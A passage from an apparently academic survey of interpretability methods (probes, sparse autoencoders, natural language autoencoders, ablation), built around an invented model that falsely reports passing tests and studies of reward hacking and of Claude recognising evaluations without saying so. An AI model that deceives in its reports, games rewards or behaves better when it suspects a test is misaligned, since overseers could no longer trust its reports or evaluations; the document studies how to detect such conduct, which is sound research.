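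Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". The first step, abduction, infers the hidden factors behind the original run. The second, action, swaps in the new activations. The third, prediction, computes the output with the hidden factors held fixed. They say that ordinary activation patching performs only the action step, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are therefore intervention results described as counterfactuals.

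This seems too strict when the question is only about the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that neural networks are deterministic functions that researchers can observe exactly and alter anywhere. If researchers keep the prompt, the weights and the random numbers used to pick tokens, they have no hidden factors to infer, and they can rerun the model with different layer-5 activations to see what it would have written. The objection is stronger when the question is about a concept. To ask whether the model would have reported the test results truthfully if it had not represented deception, researchers must decide which numbers make up that representation and what they would have been without it. They could set a feature to zero or to its average, and the two choices may lead to different answers.

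Readability claims belong on the association rung, effect claims on the intervention rung and contribution claims on the counterfactual rung. Identity claims do not fit on a single rung. Joshi and colleagues treat them mainly as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out all but one answer. Even when an experiment is on the right rung, its results can fit several labels.

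The ladder also has no level for intent. Suppose that removing the "deception" feature would have made the false report truthful. This could be true whether the model knew that the company wanted the truth or had picked up a habit in training of ending reports on good news. Forensic scientists would distinguish these possibilities, just as they distinguish a stabbing from a murder.

The forensic levels do not specify which experiment to run, so a researcher who relied on them alone might compare thousands of probe readings without changing an activation. Those readings all belong on the ladder's association rung and cannot by themselves settle an effect or contribution claim. In an audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods supported.

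### Whether an unused signal is a representation

Under some philosophical accounts, a signal is a representation only if the system uses it. A signal that a probe can read but the model never uses does not represent anything by those standards.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. If a probe can predict the property from the activations on unseen inputs, the activations carry information about it. To test for use, an experimenter ablates that information while leaving information about other properties roughly unchanged, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model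 continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the ablation has disturbed something else.

Harding's test for misrepresentation corrects the suspected error in a model's activations. Suppose BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the explanation passes the test.

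*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four criteria for the more specific claim that a signal works like a belief. The signal should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it to decide what to write. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient alone. Probes trained to detect whether a model took statements to be true had scored over 80% on common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". To illustrate the last criterion, they imagine shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper over an umbrella for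 a walk in the rain, it was relying on the signal.

These standards would exclude some signals that are easy to read. Kompella and Mahajan's refusal axis may be one of them. It tracked refusals but rarely produced one when they added it. If further tests confirm that the model does not use the axis, then it carries information about refusal but does not represent refusal in Harding's sense.

The main argument for requiring use is that things carry information whether or not anything uses it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age with no cognitive system involved, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveler uses the map to find streets and does nothing that depends on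 the ink, so for that traveler the map represents only the streets. Without a restriction like this, a model would represent everything that happens to correlate with its activations, and saying that it "represents deception" would explain very little.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give reasons to keep a broader sense of "representation". They distinguish representations as information, as usable information and as information that a system actually uses, and regard none of these as the correct notion. Requiring actual use leaves out states that will matter only later. Someone who memorizes a foreign phrase by its sound can't act on its meaning at first, but the stored phrase becomes useful as they learn the language. Developers who retrain a network for a new task rely on information that it may not have used before. A safety team could have good reason to care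 that a model's activations distinguish tests from real use, even if the model's behavior doesn't yet depend on the difference.

Lack of use is also hard to establish, because a signal unused in one task may matter in another. Harding defines representation relative to a task. Yetman objects that representation defined this way explains too little, since having a map of Toronto should help to explain any trip across the city, not just one route. Also, not every causal influence counts as use. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke might affect how a frog catches prey, but not because of anything the stroke represents.

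The disagreement is partly about what the word "representation" means. Harding calls her criteria building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, and Yetman claims only that his are sufficient, so neither has to deny that an unused signal could be a representation. A readability claim avoids the issue because it is only about what a probe can predict.

Claims about what a feature represents are harder to support without evidence that the model uses the feature. If "deception" and "failed tests" always occur together in the data, the data alone can't show which label is right. Researchers could change the feature and check whether the model hides things in situations unrelated to tests. This is a strong practical reason to look for evidence of use before accepting a label, however one defines a representation.

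### Where the forensic analogy fails

DNA on a knife is a trace of what someone did, not a cause of the stabbing. A feature might have helped cause the false report, or it might be a by-product of whatever did. A contribution claim is therefore about the evidence itself, unlike a proposition about a stabbing.

Unlike forensic scientists, researchers can also rerun the episode they are studying. They can restore the prompt, change one feature and observe the model's next report, so they can sometimes test a contribution claim directly instead of relying on the traces the episode left. This works less well when the model worked for hours with outside systems that have since changed, or when nobody saved what a faithful rerun requires. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a model whose weights are private.

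In a criminal case, the defense has every reason to propose a good alternative to the prosecution's proposition. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* says that if the defense is not meaningfully consulted, the prosecution's scientist should choose an alternative that is consistent with the best defense and comes close to covering all the other possibilities. In interpretability, the same researchers usually choose both propositions. They could make a "deception" feature look impressive by comparing it only with random noise, when the serious alternative is that it is a feature for failed tests. *DNA Transfer in Forensic Science* reports that forensic guidelines recommend setting the propositions before anyone knows the results. This would partly solve the problem, since researchers often label a feature only after seeing when it is active. Forensic scientists also leave the offense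 level, including questions of intent, to judges and juries, whereas the researchers who found a feature may also be the ones who announce that the model meant to deceive.

Researchers have little background data on how often features are active when nothing is wrong. Forensic science has a similar problem. *Who Packed the Drugs?*, a study of DNA on drug packaging, notes that after ten years of extensive research on DNA transfer there were still no knowledge bases suitable for routine casework. Data on features should be easier to collect, since a developer can run a model on thousands of ordinary tasks and count how often the "deception" feature is active in truthful reports. But the counts may not apply to the next version of the model, or to a new SAE with different features. For claims about intent, it is also unclear which episodes to count. Researchers in a DNA experiment know who held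 the knife because they arranged it, but researchers studying a model have no comparable way to be sure which of its false reports were deliberate.

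## What detecting a representation shows

To support a readability claim, researchers need labeled examples and a classifier. In the invented case of the false test report, they might take 2,000 of the model's reports, check each one against its test log, and label it 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. They save the activation $h$ at the last word of each report, from a layer of their choice. A linear probe turns this activation into a probability that the report is false:

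$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring $p$ as close as possible to the labels, without changing the language model. The researchers then test the probe on reports that they kept out of training. Some give its accuracy, and others give the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

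Even if the probe is right 95% of the time, it may have learned to do the task itself instead of finding an answer the model had already computed. The wording of the log and the report may reveal the answer, so a program with no access to the activations would be just as accurate. Or the probe may have detected something that usually accompanies false reports, such as failed tests.

### What the probe and the training data contribute

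Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probes on a control task, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

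| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at predicting parts of speech. But the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at predicting meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

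*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags make an unnatural comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. Researchers still use controls of this kind, and although each tests for only one shortcut, they can design one for whichever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes score higher than this control, with an average AUROC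 advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

Even a selective probe can find a property that the network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell the tense of new sentences 82.2% of the time from the activations of a network trained on this version, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 60%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

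Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial test in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The insertion was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the activations well above chance. These were small networks that predate today's language models, but the explanation is general. Training rewards a network for getting the task right, so irrelevant information can remain if it does no harm. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a low probe score can be more informative than a high one. Finding out whether a network uses a property requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the property and checks whether the output changes.

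### Floors and ceilings

A raw score also depends on how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with two reference points. The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. Garg states both in terms of $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. If the probe scores $s$, the floor is $f$ and the ceiling is $c$, then the normalized score is

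$$U = \frac{s - f}{c - f}.$$

It is 0 when the probe only matches the floor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. For categorical properties, accuracy replaces $R^2$.

One of Garg's examples is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other color. A linear probe could tell whether each square was black, white or empty 74% of the time, when chance was 46%. But a classifier that knew only who had placed each disc, and ignored every flip, reached 80%. The list of moves fully determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%, and

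$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30.$$

The probe is far above chance and still provides no evidence that the network keeps track of the flips.

In another example, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays whose writers had set out to reveal the attribute. As Garg says, such scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. The word-sequence classifier scored so high that the experiment could not have shown much either way.

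The ceiling matters when researchers test a probe on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a different kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in $R^2$ does not show that the representation deteriorated.

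A floor depends on which description someone chooses as "simple". Garg's floors for language models come mostly from letter and word counts, and a better text classifier would raise them. Garg therefore recommends stating the comparison before looking at any probe scores, just as forensic guidelines recommend stating propositions in advance.

Research on reward hacking shows that a simple baseline can perform as well as a probe. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model trained on arithmetic problems, with a bug planted in the program that checked its answers. On held-out data, probes detected almost perfectly when the model exploited the bug. However, the model exploited it only by copying a value from the prompt, and a simple search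 of the model's output detected this equally well.

The invented test report has the same weakness. Anyone can see that it is false by comparing it with the log, so a probe that detects false reports can't add anything to that check. A probe could add more if it gave a warning before the model had written the report, but it would have to predict a false report better than the prompt and the log do. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* pursues this idea by estimating reward hacking token by token from SAE features. Context may matter even with a good detector. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* applies activation-based scores to agents in simulated environments and concludes that activations alone are not enough to mitigate reward hacking.

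### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the scan that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability produces similar artifacts. They replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could then predict from the activations whether a review was positive, with better-than-chance accuracy on held-out sentences.

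A randomized BERT has information about the sentences, unlike the dead salmon, which had none about the photographs. Different words produce different vectors, and random layers do not erase all the differences. The readability claim is therefore true even here, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

A simple safeguard is to run the same analysis on a trained network and a randomized copy, then test whether the trained one gives a stronger result. Méloux and colleagues find that this eliminates some false discoveries from probing and substantially shrinks other effects, but they still call passing this test a very low bar. They see the underlying problem as several incompatible explanations fitting the same measurements, which also makes identity claims difficult.

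### How features get their labels

Researchers usually have a language model label an SAE feature from the passages that activate it most, and they can then check the label on new passages. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this procedure to single neurons. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description and then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into the 10 on which the neuron was active and the 10 on which it was inactive. The score is the share of passages sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.87 for a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once and 0.57 for an ordinary small network.

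This score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and it depends heavily on which inactive passages the test includes. Suppose a feature responds to failed tests but is labeled "deception". The 10 active passages are all false reports that followed failed tests. If the 10 inactive passages are random web pages, a judge using the label sorts all 20 correctly, and the label scores 1.0. If five of the inactive passages are instead lies about other subjects, the judge wrongly marks those five as active, and the score drops to 0.75.

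Labels can also get high scores when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. To score a label, they marked words in passages and asked a language model to use the label to judge which marks were in the right places. In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and randomized networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

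The likely reason is that many features in the randomized networks respond to only one or a few words, and a label such as "active on the word 'river'" is easy to write and check. These labels are correct, but they describe the text more than anything the network has learned. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts, but the label score doesn't measure this difference.

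Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept those parts close to their random starting values, and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. In one baseline, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, so some of that baseline's success may come from learning. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial activations that the researchers built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200,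 even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance.

### One concept, many dictionaries

Labeling a feature also assumes that the feature is a natural unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because SAE training penalizes having many features active at once and a blue square then needs one active feature instead of two. Both sets of features describe the activations correctly.

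The researchers found the same thing in real models. When they trained a second SAE on the directions of a first, a feature for "Einstein" split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger dictionaries contained finer versions of features from smaller ones, but also features that the smaller ones had missed. A "deception" feature might therefore split into several in a larger dictionary, perhaps including one for false claims about code. The researchers conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

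Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Those with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more reassuring explanation of such differences. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they covered much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed. If a researcher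 retrains an SAE and a "deception" feature reappears, it is probably not an accident of one run. But a feature for failed tests would reappear just as reliably, so this check cannot show which label is right.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic) introduced a method that describes activations in sentences, without a fixed dictionary. The method trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to compute the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

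The training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for an explanation $z$ from which the reconstructor's estimate $\hat h(z)$ comes close to the true activation $h$:

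$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its original way of writing. The reconstructor keeps training on the new explanations. By the end, its estimates account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the first stage.

The reward depends on how accurately the activation is reconstructed, not on whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text was enough to identify the activation. A library call number identifies a book without describing its plot. Similarly, a false sentence can identify an activation if the verbalizer and the reconstructor both associate that sentence with it.

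True and informative explanations can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "it points north or south" rules out half the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected error as it would without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward. The paper's alternative method rewards explanations for narrowing down the possibilities, and unsupported claims increased less during training with this method.

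Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French to test whether the two models had developed a private code. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information. They also studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are good support for the explanations because they existed independently of the verbalizer.

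Many claims in the explanations are nevertheless false. Lek and colleagues examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split the explanations into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text that the activation came from. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In an example from an autoencoder they trained themselves, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three wrong names. Yet a judge given only the explanations from the released autoencoders could answer questions about the texts, such as their topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, as does the example above, where the wrong names still convey that the passage is about somebody's real name.

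A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. For example, the activation might encode a guess about the user's nationality that doesn't appear in the text. But readers can't easily tell such guesses from details the verbalizer made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, instead of accepting a whole explanation because it reconstructs the activation well.

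More training does not solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests based on auditing, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but long training made some results worse. Their extended autoencoder, which can use several layers and positions at once, makes fewer false claims.

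### Did Claude believe that it was in a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to support the claim that, in some cases, "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Such cases matter because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

For each transcript, the researchers took the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 random positions in its responses. The verbalizer wrote an explanation for each, and another model judged whether the explanation indicated awareness of a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 explanations did. In ordinary programming sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), which they took as an approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they also ran, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test.

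Two transcripts out of 50 give only a rough estimate of the noise. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% would not stand out. The rule also magnifies small differences. If each explanation wrongly mentions a test with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts with at least one such error is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}.$$

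A noise level of 4% corresponds to $q = 0.08\%$. If text that looks like an exam raised $q$ to 0.5%, the rule would flag 22% of transcripts. Two of the researchers checked the judging model on 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time, but their agreement only confirms that the model read the explanations correctly.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not, and used it to steer the model. On six evaluations, adding this direction raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the rate. These results are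 good evidence that the explanations track something connected with tests.

The detected representation could be a belief about the model's own situation ("I am in a test now") or recognition of a type of text ("this is a benchmark question"). Some of the explanations counted as awareness only describe a task as fitting the format of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, or resembling a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A tutor can recognize an exam question without thinking that she is taking the exam. The realistic prompts do not distinguish between the two possibilities. For example, one rewrites a multiple-choice GPQA question as a chemist's request for help, which removes both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test. Both flagged programming sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can respond to the topic of testing when no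 test is taking place.

The method also missed awareness of being tested that the model had expressed in writing. In one evaluation, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The explanations revealed this awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even the explanations for words right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

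The measurements therefore support the weaker claim that Opus 4.6's activations often carry information about how test-like its situation is, even when the model writes nothing about it. Saying that the model "believed" it was in a test is a stronger claim. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, the signal should also stay coherent when the same situation is described differently, and the model should use it to decide what to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not calibrated and is better suited to comparisons than to absolute estimates. A more informative experiment would include real users who paste in exam questions for homework, and tests that look like casual conversation. These cases would help distinguish a detector for benchmark format, which would respond to the homework, from a detector for belief, which would respond to the disguised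 tests that the model had recognized as tests.

### Near misses, competing labels and new settings

The homework questions are near-miss inputs, which share almost everything with the original examples except the property in the label. Lek and colleagues used near misses to test whether explanations contain anything specific. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the near miss is "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge has to say who lent the book, once with the explanation for the right sentence and once with the explanation for the near miss. If the explanations mention only that somebody lent a book, the judge does equally well with both. At the start of training, the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the near-miss explanation did. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between three and eleven times. The explanations therefore became more specific,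 although they also contained more false claims. For the "deception" feature, near misses would include honest reports of failed tests and reports that are false because the model misread the log. If the feature is as active on these as on the original examples, "deception" is the wrong label.

Researchers can also test a rival label with the same kind of probe. In the Othello example, the linear probe for black and white squares fell below the floor. When researchers instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The network had represented the flips in terms of "mine" and "theirs", so a failed probe may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong label. Researchers could likewise train probes for "deception", "failed tests" and "bad news" on the same activations, then compare them on reports where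 the three labels disagree.

New settings are useful because accidental cues often do not carry over to them. Garg reexamined probes for whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, simple counts of letters and words already predict the answer 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score there means little. But the researchers who built these probes also tested them on Spanish–English translations after training them only on number comparisons. The floor dropped to 49%, while the probes reached 97%:

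$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = 0.94.$$

The probes must have found something that true statements about numbers and about translations have in common. It might be truth or how familiar a sentence sounds, since people write more true translations than false ones. Negated sentences help separate these two explanations, because people rarely write that a Spanish word does not mean "table", even when that is true. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% to 99% on negated translations, against a baseline of 50%. Familiarity cannot easily explain that result. A comparable test for the "deception" feature would use lies that have nothing to do with software, such as a bluff in a card game.

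## What removing a representation shows

To find out whether a model uses a signal that a probe can read, researchers remove the signal and run the model again. A change in behavior suggests that the model was using the signal, but they may also have removed other information that the model needed. No change suggests that the model was not using the signal, but they may have removed too little of it, or other parts of the network may have made up for the loss.

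Removing a representation can show, at most, that it is necessary for a behavior under specified conditions. This means that the behavior stops or becomes much rarer when the representation is removed by a specified method, at a specified layer and over a specified set of inputs. Removal does not show that the representation is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behavior where it would not otherwise occur.

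### Zero, mean and resample ablation

One formula covers the three common ways of ablating a direction $r$ of length 1, which turn an activation $h$ into $h'$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r + c\,r.$$

The first two terms are the formula for zero ablation, and the last puts back a chosen amount $c$. In mean ablation, $c$ is the average projection over a stated set of inputs. In resample ablation, $c$ is the projection from a run on another input, usually one chosen at random.

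Suppose the projection onto the invented "deception" direction is about 10 in truthful reports and 12 in false ones. Zero ablation removes both the 2 units that distinguish false reports and the 10 units that all reports share. If later layers rely on those 10 units, the model may break for reasons unrelated to deception. If half of the reports are false, mean ablation sets the projection to about 11 in every report, so it tests whether the model depends on the differences between reports. Resampling from truthful reports would set the projection in a false report to about 10, which tests whether the model would still have written that report with a value typical of truthful ones.

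The constant amount along a direction can be large. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a direction in BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images. In some layers, the direction accounted for 47% to 58% of the squared length of the activations, but only 0.4% to 3.2% after they subtracted the average activation.

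Resampling uses realistic values, but the result depends on which input supplies them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement prompts and found that the effect of resampling varied substantially between them.

A property may also occupy several directions. If the columns of a matrix $B$ are $k$ directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, then

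$$h' = h - BB^{\top}h$$

erases the whole subspace. With $k = 1$, this is zero ablation of a single direction.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the activations with those directions removed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was high, about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the words it had to predict.

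| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
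| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech hurt them much more than removing random directions did. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and random removal was nearly as harmful, so that result is hard to interpret.

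Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it ($p = 0.87$). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to reach conventional significance, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be easy to decode without BERT's predictions depending on it, though the table shows this only for the final layer. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the predictions got somewhat worse, mainly for layers 5 to 7.

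### Checking that the property is gone

Many researchers erase only the one direction that their probe uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this may not remove the information. Suppose an activation contains the same yes-or-no answer $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the network, like the new probe, uses the second copy, its behavior will not change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network does not use $y$.

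Jiang tested this on small networks that learned to track a quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' own accuracy by at most 4.9%. But when Jiang kept removing directions, as in amnesic probing, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design. They lost at most 4% when Jiang removed random subspaces of the same size. The networks had therefore depended on the information even when removing one direction had little effect on their accuracy.

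The same problem arises in large language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an attempt to erase information about which language a text is in. In three of four models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, but newly trained probes stayed above 99.7%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states that unchanged behavior is evidence about whether a model uses a representation only if the ablation removed that representation. After one of its ablations, a new probe still scored 0.91 to 1.00, so the study draws no causal conclusion from the unchanged behavior.

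If a new linear probe fails after erasure, this shows only that linear probes can't find the property, so some of the information may remain. In one of Jiang's networks, erasure reduced linear probes to chance, but the network still solved its task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, or it may not have needed the information at that layer.

### Comparing what is readable with what matters

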